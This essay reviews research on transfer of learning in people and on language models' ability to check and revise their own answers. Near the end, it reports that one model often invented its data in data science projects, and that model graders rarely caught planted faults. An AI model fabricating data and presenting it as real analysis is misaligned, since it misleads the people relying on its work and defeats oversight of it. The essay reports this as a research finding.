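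Debiasing training targets particular errors, often confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested computer games that show players their own biased choices, explain the error and let them practise avoiding it. A single session reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months later. However, the tests after the game used questions similar in type to those in the game, and participants knew the study was about bias.

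Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to remove those cues. They gave the confirmation-bias game to 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case for a course. In the case, modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, students decided whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The data provided covered only the races in which the engine had failed, and showed no clear link between failures and temperature. Students who asked about the other races could discover that failures were much more likely in the cold. Because of scheduling, some students played the game before the case and others after it. Those who played it first were less likely to choose to race, and their written answers contained less one-sided reasoning.

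The case was further from the training than anything in the earlier experiments on the game. It looked different, came without warning and had no apparent connection with the game, but it still required the habit the game had taught of looking for evidence that could prove a favoured idea wrong. The course timetable determined who trained first, not a random draw, so the groups might have differed in other ways. And one decision in one case can't show how often the training would help at work.

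### Training people to judge their own confidence

Self-monitoring is the part of metacognition that AI researchers most want from a model that checks its own work. If practice at judging their own accuracy on one task made people better at judging it on every task, that would be far transfer.

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019), participants made difficult visual judgements over eight sessions and rated their confidence in each judgement. Twenty-nine of them received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. An active control group of 32 did the same task but received feedback only on the visual judgements. The group given feedback on confidence became better calibrated, and the improvement also appeared with new images and in an untrained memory task. Because the improvement carried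 over from visual judgements to memory, this is one of the few reports of far transfer with an active control group.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, identified two problems with the design. Participants earned rewards for good confidence ratings during training but not in the first session, so they had a new reason to take the ratings seriously once training began. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match the reward rule, so people could have learned how to earn points without getting better at detecting their own mistakes. When the researchers ran a preregistered version that rewarded every session and corrected the instructions, they found moderate evidence that training had no effect on metacognitive performance.

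The replication changed several details, so it doesn't prove that the original result was false. But if the benefit disappears when participants have a consistent incentive, there may have been nothing to transfer to memory. The original groups were also small. According to the power calculation for brain-training trials, a trial with about 30 people per group can reliably detect only effects of around 0.7 standard deviations or larger.

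In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested whether feedback improves self-monitoring. They ran two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom learned after every answer whether it was right. Even after seven days, feedback did not improve metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones. It did improve calibration. Someone who learns that they are right 70% of the time can stop claiming to be 90% sure, but this correction is unlikely to fit a different task, where they may be right 95% of the time. For a system meant to find and fix its own errors, sensitivity matters more than calibration.

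### Trials in schools

Some school studies of metacognitive teaching report very large effects. The Queen Rania Foundation's *Metacognition and self-regulation* (2021), part of a guide to education research, lists effect sizes of 2.8 for strategies for solving mathematics problems, 2.7 for reading strategies and 2.6 for a computer tutor that asked students to explain their steps. An effect size of 2.8 would place the average taught pupil above more than 99% of the comparison group. Hardly anything in education improves general ability that much, so the most likely explanation is that the tests closely matched lessons that the comparison group never had.

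Broad courses in thinking have smaller effects, and these shrink on tests further from what was taught. Herrnstein and colleagues (1986) studied 895 Venezuelan pupils, about 13 years old, some of whom took a course in thinking and decision-making four days a week for a year. By niplav's figures, the course raised scores by 0.43 and 0.35 standard deviations on two tests of general abilities, but by only 0.11 on the Cattell test, which relies on abstract patterns. That is still a larger gain than brain training usually produces, but it took far more teaching. Whole classes took the course together, so the number of independent units was much smaller than 895, and a few good teachers could have influenced the result.

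Several promising programmes in England did worse when independent evaluators tested them on a larger scale:

- Philosophy for Children has pupils discuss questions such as whether it is ever right to lie. In a first trial in 48 primary schools, pupils made about two months' extra progress in reading and mathematics. They had started behind the comparison schools, however, so some catching up was likely anyway. A second trial in almost 200 schools found no benefit for the reading of disadvantaged pupils, its main outcome.
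- ReflectED taught primary pupils to record and think about how they learn. The first trial, in 30 schools, found four months' extra progress in mathematics and two months' less in reading. A later, larger trial found no benefit in mathematics.
- Cognitive acceleration lessons use puzzling science problems and ask pupils to explain how they reached their answers. Its developers, Philip Adey and Michael Shayer, had reported better exam results years later, even in English, which would be a striking case of far transfer. A large trial of an updated version in secondary schools found no improvement even in science.

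Teachers in the larger trials may have delivered the lessons less faithfully than the developers wanted, and a standard reading test could miss real benefits such as better discussion. Even so, the larger trials did not find the improvement in ordinary schoolwork that these programmes promised.

A trial in Uganda had a narrower aim and a much clearer result. Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 120 primary schools to normal teaching or to nine lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. The lessons taught 12 concepts, for instance that a treatment which helped one person may not help others, and that a fair test needs a comparison group. Among more than 10,000 children, 69% of those who had the lessons passed a test on these concepts, compared with 27% of the others. The advantage was still there a year later. The test covered exactly what the lessons taught, so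 this is near transfer. But the concepts apply to claims about almost any treatment, and children and their families will meet such claims throughout their lives. *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically* (Oxman, Nsangi and Martínez García, 2024) describes later work by members of the same research group to find the best ways to teach such concepts to older pupils.

### Why specific rules travel further

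Successful training seems to work more by teaching a rule that applies in many situations than by improving thinking in general. The law of large numbers applies to restaurants, job interviews and sports, and comparison classes apply to most forecasts. A student who looks for the missing races in a business case is using a rule that would also work in medicine. None of these rules makes a person better at problems it doesn't apply to, and no trial has shown that learning one makes the next easier to learn.

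The successful lesson on sampling and the unsuccessful course in philosophy were evaluated with different tests, so comparing them is not quite fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) made a more direct comparison in *Considering the Opposite*. People with strong views on capital punishment read two studies, one on each side. Those given no further instruction found fault with the study they disagreed with, and their views became more extreme. Telling people to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction, and their bias largely disappeared. Most people think they are already unbiased, so telling them to be unbiased doesn't give them anything to do, but they can still carry out a specific check like the one in the second instruction.

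The form of practice also matters. Keith and Frese (2008) combined studies of people learning software or programming, with 2,183 participants in total. The studies compared training that encouraged learners to make mistakes and reflect on them with training that steered them away from mistakes. niplav reports an average advantage of 0.44 for learning from errors, rising to 0.80 on tasks where people had to adapt what they had learned. The tasks still involved software, so the transfer was not far, and the advantage appeared only when learners got clear feedback from the task that they had made an error.

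A person who knows a rule must still notice when it applies. The people in the capital-punishment experiment had their instruction in front of them. Those who learned the law of large numbers, however, had to recognise a sampling problem in a story about something else, and two weeks later they did so less often when the story's subject differed from that of their examples. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of critical-thinking education, therefore recommends practice in unfamiliar contexts.

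## Why learning stays close to what was practised

Brain training helps most on tasks that resemble the exercises, and lessons in thinking work best when they teach a specific rule. This pattern could have several causes. Distant tasks may have too little in common with the practised ones, people may not realise that what they know applies, or performance may depend on a mental capacity that practice doesn't change. All three could be true of people at once, but they lead to different expectations about a machine.

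### Identical elements

A tradition in education going back to Plato held that studying subjects such as mathematics trains the mind in general, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice has such broad effects. In one experiment, people practised marking every word containing both *e* and *s*, and took other word-marking tests before and after. In another, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better at judging rectangles, but nearly all of them improved less on other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that words like "attention" and "memory" are names for large collections of separate habits.

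They explained the transfer they did find by identical elements, meaning parts of the practised task that recur in the new one. Someone who discovers that their guesses are usually too low can add a little to each guess, which works for triangles as well as rectangles. On this theory, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare, because distant tasks share few elements.

A US National Academies book on learning gives an extreme example. A student learned to remember long strings of digits by treating them as running times, so that 3591 became 3 minutes 59.1 seconds for a mile. When researchers tested him with letters, he was back to about seven items, because he couldn't turn letters into running times.

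Thorndike and Woodworth measured how well people performed and acknowledged that practice might instead help people learn a new task faster. Their tests would have missed such a benefit, which matters for the rate of self-improvement.

The theory was also vague about what counts as an element. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes an early challenge by the psychologist Charles Judd (1908), who had boys throw darts at an underwater target. Light bends at the surface, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Judd explained this to half of the boys. The explanation made no significant difference at first, but it helped them when he changed the depth of the water. A defender of identical elements could reply that the principle of refraction was the shared element. But if researchers identify the elements only after seeing whether transfer occurred, their reasoning is circular,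 as the National Academies book points out.

### From shared rules to smaller operations

The psychologists Singley and Anderson avoided this circularity by writing the elements as production rules, which are instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". They taught people three text editors in different orders. Two were line editors, which handle text a line at a time, and the third displayed a full screen. They could simulate editing in all three with 107 rules. Many of the rules for planning an edit were the same in each editor, while those for particular keystrokes differed. Singley and Anderson could therefore predict transfer by counting the rules that two editors shared and how often people used them.

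The rules predicted 33% transfer between the line editors and the screen editor, but people showed 62%. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, argues that the rules were too large because each one mixes details of a particular task with operations that many tasks use.

Taatgen illustrates this with a task in which people see the letter C and press a key with their ring finger. One rule looks up which finger goes with the letter, and another presses the key. Taatgen breaks these two rules into eight operations, most of which just compare two pieces of information or copy one from place to place, for instance from vision to memory. In his model, about 1,700 such operations are enough to build every skill. Practice joins operations that often occur together into larger units. Units that aren't specific to letters or fingers can be reused in any task with the same structure.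 With these smaller elements, the model predicted transfer between the text editors better than the original rules did.

The smaller operations also make far transfer possible in principle. Taatgen simulates experiments in which people practised switching between tasks and then improved at the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells. In the model, preparing for what is coming helps with both tasks, so practising one builds units that the model can reuse in the other.

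A theory like this has to explain why far transfer is so rare, given that its average effect is close to zero in trials with active control groups. One explanation that fits Taatgen's model is that years of varied tasks have already given adults most of the general units they need. Further practice would then mainly add rules that work for a single task, as it does in the last stage of learning in the model. Taatgen cites a little evidence for this idea from a 1993 study by Frensch and Geary, in which extra practice at simple sums did little to help adults with longer additions. The researchers assumed that their participants were already too skilled at simple sums to benefit.

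### The radiation problem

People can also fail to use an element they already have. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students this problem. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy only the tumour?

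Few people think of the solution, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before trying the problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but they are mined with explosives that a large force would set off but small groups would not. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road to arrive at the same time.

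In some experiments, Gick and Holyoak gave students a hint that a story they had read might help, without saying how. The percentages who found the solution were:

| Experiment | No relevant story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students could reread the story | 8% | not tested | 76% |
| Students memorised it with two irrelevant stories | not tested | 20% | 92% |
| Students memorised it on its own | 10% | 41% | 76% |

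Forgetting does not explain why the hint helped. Among students who memorised three stories, those with and without the hint had both recalled about three-quarters of the details of the general's story. Yet 12 of the 15 students without the hint said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. Another 20 students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes, memorised the general's story, and then returned to the problem. Even with the problem fresh in their minds, only 35% used the story to solve it before they got a hint.

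The groups were small (one had only ten people), but Pedone (2001) reports a similar pattern across Gick and Holyoak's experiments. About 10% of people found the solution with no story and about 30% with one, and a hint added roughly 50 percentage points. The hint showed that the students had the right knowledge, but from it they also learned that something they had just read was useful, so they had at most three stories to check. Gick and Holyoak point out that in everyday life, almost anything in memory might be relevant.

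The degree of similarity also mattered. In another version of the story, the general divides the army in the same way to put on an impressive parade. With a hint, 49% of students who read this version solved the radiation problem, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack. A theory of shared elements would predict this lower rate, because the parade story has less in common with the radiation problem.

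One experiment came closer to reflection, because students had to use their own earlier answers. They first suggested ways for the general to take the fortress, then tried the radiation problem with a hint to use those suggestions. Of the 22 who thought of sending small groups down different roads, nine went on to solve the radiation problem, compared with three of the other 23. Bad ideas also carried over. Many students had suggested sending groups one after another down a single road, and 42% of them then proposed spreading the rays over time, compared with 14% of the others. This would not work, since the healthy tissue would receive the same treatment as the tumour.

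Later researchers tried to help people notice the connection. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people rarely noticed it even when experimenters stated the principle behind the story. Reading two similar stories helped in one study, but not in another where a different experimenter presented the problem in a new typeface and ink colour. In a third, reading three stories instead of one helped, but only if people made specific comparisons between them.

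### The many ways a task can be far

The change of experimenter and typeface shows that tasks can be distant in ways that have nothing to do with their subject. The taxonomy by Barnett and Ceci, *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, separates these kinds of distance. Six of its nine dimensions describe the context:

- the field of knowledge
- the physical setting
- the time since learning
- the purpose of the task
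- whether people work alone or with others
- the form of the task, such as written or spoken.

The other three concern what transfers: the type of skill, the kind of change in performance that researchers measure, and the demands on memory.

Under this scheme, the radiation experiments tested transfer that was far in subject, from warfare to medicine, but near in time and setting. The hint changed the demands on memory, because students who had it only needed to apply an idea, while the rest also had to recognise that one of the stories was relevant. Time needs its own dimension because transfer can narrow within weeks, as it did after the lessons on the law of large numbers.

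Barnett and Ceci conclude that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but that researchers have not tested many of the most important ones. How far apart two tasks are also depends on who is judging. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* explains that novices group problems differently from experts. An expert might see the fortress and tumour problems as the same, while a beginner might notice only that one involves soldiers and the other rays. The same piece discusses research by Menendez (2026), which found that the similarity learners themselves perceive between tasks predicts transfer.

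### What schooling improves

If years of varied schooling raised general ability, transfer would not have to depend on shared elements. Schooling does raise intelligence scores. Norway extended compulsory education from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. Researchers compared men from these areas and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised their scores at age 19 by 3.7 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

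*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) investigated what the gains from schooling consist of. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise as general ability. If schooling improved general ability, each test score should rise in proportion to how closely that test is related to general ability. Improvements in separate skills would produce a less regular pattern.

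The study followed 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and all were due to take ten different tests at about 70. Ritchie and colleagues compared three statistical models. In one, schooling affected test scores only through general ability, and in another it also directly affected scores on two of the tests. The third had no link from schooling to general ability, only direct effects on seven tests, and it fitted the data best even after a penalty for its extra complexity. The seven included tests of reasoning and of memory for stories. The other three, which had no link to schooling in this model, all relied on working memory.

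This is evidence against a general gain but doesn't rule one out. All three models fitted well, and in one check the best model was only slightly ahead. The participants had taken only one test as children, so Ritchie and colleagues could not measure how each person's general ability had changed. A general benefit in early adulthood might also have faded by 70. Still, the result shows how training can produce wide competence without improving general ability. Someone who improves on seven of ten tests will have a higher total score, even if each improvement came from learning something different.

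### Three causes of failure and what they predict for a machine

If transfer fails because tasks share no elements, a hint cannot help, because the learner has nothing useful to remember. On this account, an AI system that practises fixing bugs would improve at other tasks only to the extent that they use the same operations. It could still get better at fixing bugs, and developers could make it more widely capable by training it on more tasks, much as schools do with children. Even a system that practised AI research might improve unevenly, because research includes choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, and a gain in one of these might not spread to the others.

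If learning fails to transfer because the learner doesn't recognise shared elements, prompting or retrieval should produce large gains. An agent's notes from past attempts are like the students' memorised stories. A search that matched only the wording of notes would probably miss the connection between the fortress and the tumour, because the two texts use different words. Telling the agent which note is relevant would produce a sudden improvement without any new training. These gains are limited by what the stored knowledge makes possible, but better retrieval would also make later lessons more useful, so it could speed up improvement.

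If a system's capacity were fixed, by contrast, practice and good notes would help it make fuller use of its network, but gains would shrink as it approached the limit of what that network can do. Developers can raise this limit by building a larger network or letting the system process more text at once, whereas people seem unable to enlarge their working memory much by training it. If the system helped to design its own larger successor, the limit could rise with each round.

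Researchers can test for these causes more directly in a machine than in a person. They can give a model the relevant lesson to see whether recognition was the problem, train it on the missing skill, or repeat the task with a larger model. The last test is the hardest to interpret because larger models usually also learn more from their training data, so a better score could come from greater knowledge as well as greater capacity.

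## How far a language model can improve its answers by checking them

In the simplest kind of reflection, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it, then repeats the criticism and revision for a fixed number of rounds or until it ends the loop itself. The model stores nothing for later questions, so it cannot transfer any improvement to them. But the loop shows how much a model can gain from checking its own answers, and more elaborate kinds of reflection often depend on the same ability.

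Two results from 2023 started the debate. Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, improved results on a range of tasks by having one model write, criticise and revise its answers without extra training. Huang and colleagues then found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Stav and colleagues describe the further criticism that some reported gains relied on access to the correct answers. For example, a program that stops revising once an answer matches the key can never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

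Both results come from models that are now several generations old. Developers have since trained many models to check their reasoning before they answer, so these models correct some of their errors during the first attempt. Researchers have also begun to count separately how many wrong answers revision corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong, which explains much of the earlier disagreement.

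### Answers fixed and answers broken

There are two ways for an answer to be right after a revision. Either it was right before and the model kept it, or it was wrong and the model fixed it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, build a mathematical model of the loop from these two cases. CL, the confidence level, is the chance that a right answer stays right. CS, the critique score, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. It follows that:

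next accuracy = CL × accuracy + CS × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose CL is 0.95, CS is 0.20, and a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at first. Revision keeps 57 of those and fixes 8 of the other 40, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Two more rounds bring it to about 0.69 and then 0.72. The gains shrink because the model has fewer wrong answers left to fix and more right ones to break. Accuracy stops changing when the two balance, at:

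limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Here the limit is an accuracy of 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.80. At that accuracy, each round fixes an average of 4 answers in every 100 and breaks 4. A model that starts at 0.85 gets worse, because the first round breaks an average of 4.25 answers in every 100 and fixes only 3. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by CL − CS, which is 0.75 here, so five rounds cover about three-quarters of the distance, whether the model starts above or below the limit.

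If a perfect verifier, such as a program that can tell which answers are right, checks the answers, it can send back only the wrong ones. CL is then 1, which raises the limit on accuracy to 1 for any CS above zero. With CS still at 0.20, the model that started at 0.60 would reach 0.68 after one round and almost 0.96 after ten.

Both limits assume that CL and CS stay constant from round to round. In practice, a model may fix its easiest mistakes first, which would make CS fall. If a model has a 40% chance per round of fixing each of half its wrong answers and no chance of fixing the rest, CS is 0.20 in the first round, as before. But a model that started at 0.60 could never get past 0.80, even with a perfect verifier.

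Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of questions. The models got no outside feedback and answered each question again with their previous answer in the prompt. Yang and colleagues measured CL and CS from one revision and used them to predict the next few. Over five rounds, the predicted curves were close to the actual ones. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, also found that repeated revision stopped changing the results on six tasks. This usually happened after one round for multiple-choice questions and somewhat later for free writing.

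### Revision without outside help

Whether revision helps depends on how a model's initial accuracy compares with its limit. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked which answers revision corrected and which it made wrong in 29 models that anyone can download and run. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic problems, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

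Two of Zhang's results show how much the gain from checking depends on a model's initial accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers in arithmetic, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B corrected the same share of its wrong answers about the passages. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, while the larger model's fell by 1.1. The smaller model had started at 17%, far below the limit of about 65% that its two rates imply, whereas the larger one had started at 89%, slightly above its limit of about 87%.

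As models improve, they have fewer errors left to correct, and those errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models answered 94% of questions correctly but fixed only 17% of its errors, compared with 27% and 29% for the other two. Better procedures help somewhat. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a model looks for the faulty step in its reasoning and starts again from there. The method corrected 10.8% of wrong answers but made 3.9% of right answers wrong. At those rates, revision would still lower the accuracy of any model that was already more than about 73% accurate.

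The type of task matters at least as much as the model. Stav and colleagues tried one round of revision on five models, and the average gain was significant on every benchmark. It was largest on SAT, the logic problem in which solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where revision removed about two-thirds of the errors. Their counts of fixed and broken answers also make it possible to work out CL, CS and the limit for each test:

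| Task | Model | First answer | Revised answer | CL | CS | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 89% |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 0.97 | 0.25 | 88% |
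| Expert-level exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Expert-level exam, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 0.73 | 0.16 | 37% |

The limits are rough because they are extrapolated from a single revision to indefinitely many. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5's results varied widely by task. It kept every right answer on SAT but abandoned more than a third of its right answers on the puzzles. On the exam, it kept only 23% of its right answers, not far above the 12% of wrong answers it fixed. If these two rates (CL and CS) were equal, the revised answer would be just as likely to be right whether the first one was right or wrong, and revising would be no better than starting again.

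Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check the answers in each type of puzzle. Revision helped more on the types rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). So far, self-checking looks more like a collection of checks that work on particular tasks than a general skill, which is much how Thorndike and Woodworth described attention in people.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports more favourable results, averaged over several models and about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75% to 82% on a set of mathematics problems and from 80% to 81% on common-sense questions. The most impressive gain, from 19% to 41%, was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Random guessing would score about 25%, so something other than a lack of scientific knowledge, such as badly formatted answers, was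 probably lowering the first score. A second attempt could fix that without any better reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, whose training already included examples of checking and reflection, stayed close to its first score on most tasks.

People may be better than models at this kind of revision. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had both answer a question, look at the answer again, and keep or change it. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, people improved from 83% to 88% on average. None of the five main models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, changed by more than about 1.5 points, and the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 did no better. All five also got worse at guessing a film review's star rating, partly because the instructions asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral instruction reduced the loss but did not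 remove it.

The SAT results show that a model can improve an answer by revising it, even without new information. A logical formula contains everything a model needs to check a proposed solution, so a model that skipped the check the first time can do it the second time. Tao and colleagues' argument that revision cannot bring a model closer to the right answer without new information is therefore too strong. It is more convincing for questions of fact, where a model that doesn't know the answer cannot calculate it.

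### Feedback from outside

Even one bit of outside information can help. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues told models only whether each answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o scored 79% when it revised unaided and 87% with this signal. Much of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone, since models kept at least 97% of them. They had more trouble fixing wrong answers. Ruling out the first choice and guessing among the other three would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that, and Mistral Large managed only 17% because it often repeated the answer that had just been marked wrong.

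The Reflexion method shows the same contrast between internal and external correction. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, average accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 75% to 65% when models used Reflexion without outside tools, and rose to 81% when they used it with tools. Four other datasets showed the same pattern.

Language models improve their answers more when feedback is more specific. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated ordinary sentences into a formal language for timing requirements. Their accuracy was 10 to 27 points higher when the feedback identified the mistake than when they were told only that they were wrong and should try again. Both groups had the same number of attempts, so the difference came from the content of the feedback.

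Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tried to find out whether models struggle more to find their mistakes or to fix them. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and mathematics. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. The pass rates for two of the strongest models were:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
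| First answer | 29.5% | 18.7% |
| After four revisions without guidance | 31.3% | 20.8% |
| After four revisions, with a list of the items missed each time | 94.7% | 98.4% |

When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini the full checklist and let it revise by itself, it reached 76%. They conclude that models can often fix an answer but can't identify what needs fixing. This is probably right, though the experiment exaggerates the difference between the two abilities. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution as well as a fault.

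Models can find some faults without help, particularly those that users complain about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved the problem a user had raised in 70% of cases without seeing the user's comment, and in 89% after seeing it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. Small models also seem to be poor at writing feedback for themselves. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, they saw the correct answers to questions they had got wrong, wrote hints that left out the answers, and tried again with the hints. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average.

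### Feedback Friction

If finding mistakes were the only obstacle, a model given good enough feedback should eventually solve every problem within its ability. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction*. A solver model attempted each problem. If it failed, a second model, usually GPT-4.1 mini, compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one was available, then explained the mistake without giving the answer away. The solver tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

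The solvers were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which reasoned at length before answering. They worked on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, factual questions and multiplication. Jiang and colleagues also estimated each solver's target accuracy, which it would reach if it made full use of the feedback.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so the larger gap amounts to a handful of problems. Both Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. But when the multiplication required base 16 rules, no solver exceeded 20% accuracy, though the feedback for this task was less reliable.

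The solvers in this experiment stopped as soon as they were right, so CL was 1 and the simple formula predicts eventual accuracy of 100%. Accuracy plateaued instead, which suggests that CS fell sharply on the remaining problems. A plateau isn't inevitable, since Yang and colleagues saw accuracy rise to 100% when they gave models a perfect verifier. One difference is that most of the solvers in *Feedback Friction* ran with randomness switched off, which makes them more likely to repeat wrong answers. Even on multiple-choice questions, where they could have found the answer by elimination, solvers often kept returning to one or two wrong options.

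Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having two of the Llama models generate 25 answers in each round and discarding any that had already failed. Accuracy improved but stayed below the target. Another model classified the errors that Claude never fixed. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. The solver's confidence in its first answer did not predict which errors would persist, nor did the number of reasoning steps in a problem or, on factual questions, how well known the subject was.

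Gains can also level off when the feedback comes from running a program. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model revised written instructions for using software tools after seeing how they had failed. The success rate rose from 67% to 77% over two revisions, then fell to 75% after a third.

### What the newest models gain

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 19 models on writing short texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count or a required last word for certain sentences. After each draft, a program accurately listed every remaining fault. With up to eight revisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%.

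These scores show that the best models can now follow exact feedback almost every time on tasks within their ability, and that friction is not a fixed property of language models. They don't measure how much the feedback helped, because they include first drafts that needed no revision. Counting words is also much easier than competition mathematics.

Using feedback also seems to be a separate ability from writing a good first draft. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same Qwen-written drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 85% of the time and Qwen, the larger model, 16%. Across the 19 models, failed revisions often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

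On longer and more realistic work, the strongest models gain very little from feedback. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models find a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper. Another model, or sometimes the same one, graded the result against 26 criteria and commented on each. The writer then revised its work twice. In a second version of the experiment, the writer revised twice without any grades or comments. In a third, it had the same total allowance of time and actions in one long session. The final scores, averaged over the six models other than the writer, included:

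| Writer | Two revisions with feedback | Two revisions without feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 78% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 8% | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had little room to improve, since their first submissions already scored about 90%. The models could also run their own code in every version, so they could still use outside feedback when revising without a grader. Haiku 4.5 benefited most from the grader's feedback because it often invented its data, which broke the rules and scored zero. It rarely corrected this until a grader pointed it out.

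The long sessions are an important check that most studies of revision lack. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and one other model, a single session with the full allowance came within about three points of the score with feedback. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback may therefore come from doing more work. Stav and colleagues, for example, compared revised answers with first answers, but not with a longer first attempt or the best of several attempts, so some of the gains they found might have appeared without any self-criticism.

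Alexander also found that weaker graders generally did not improve the work of stronger writers. The most capable system has no stronger model to learn from, so to improve itself it needs feedback from another source, such as tests or experiments. High grades were also an unreliable sign of sound work. When Alexander planted seven different faults, one at a time, in a good submission, only the use of simulated data substantially lowered its score. Repeated rounds of models grading one another can therefore produce papers that score well but still contain serious mistakes in the analysis.

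## Whether a model's knowledge of its own errors transfers

A model that could recognise its own mistakes would gain more from revising its answers. Developers can train this skill directly by marking a model's answers and teaching it to predict the marks, but only on questions whose answers they already know. For the skill to help with new problems, a model that learns to recognise its mistakes on questions about surgery must also recognise them in subjects where its answers were never marked.

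### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open models. Nine have 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the tenth, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets covering academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, with either four or ten options per question. In each dataset, the researchers trained on about 90% of the questions and held out whole topics for the test. For example, a model might train on anatomy and surgery and be tested on ophthalmology.

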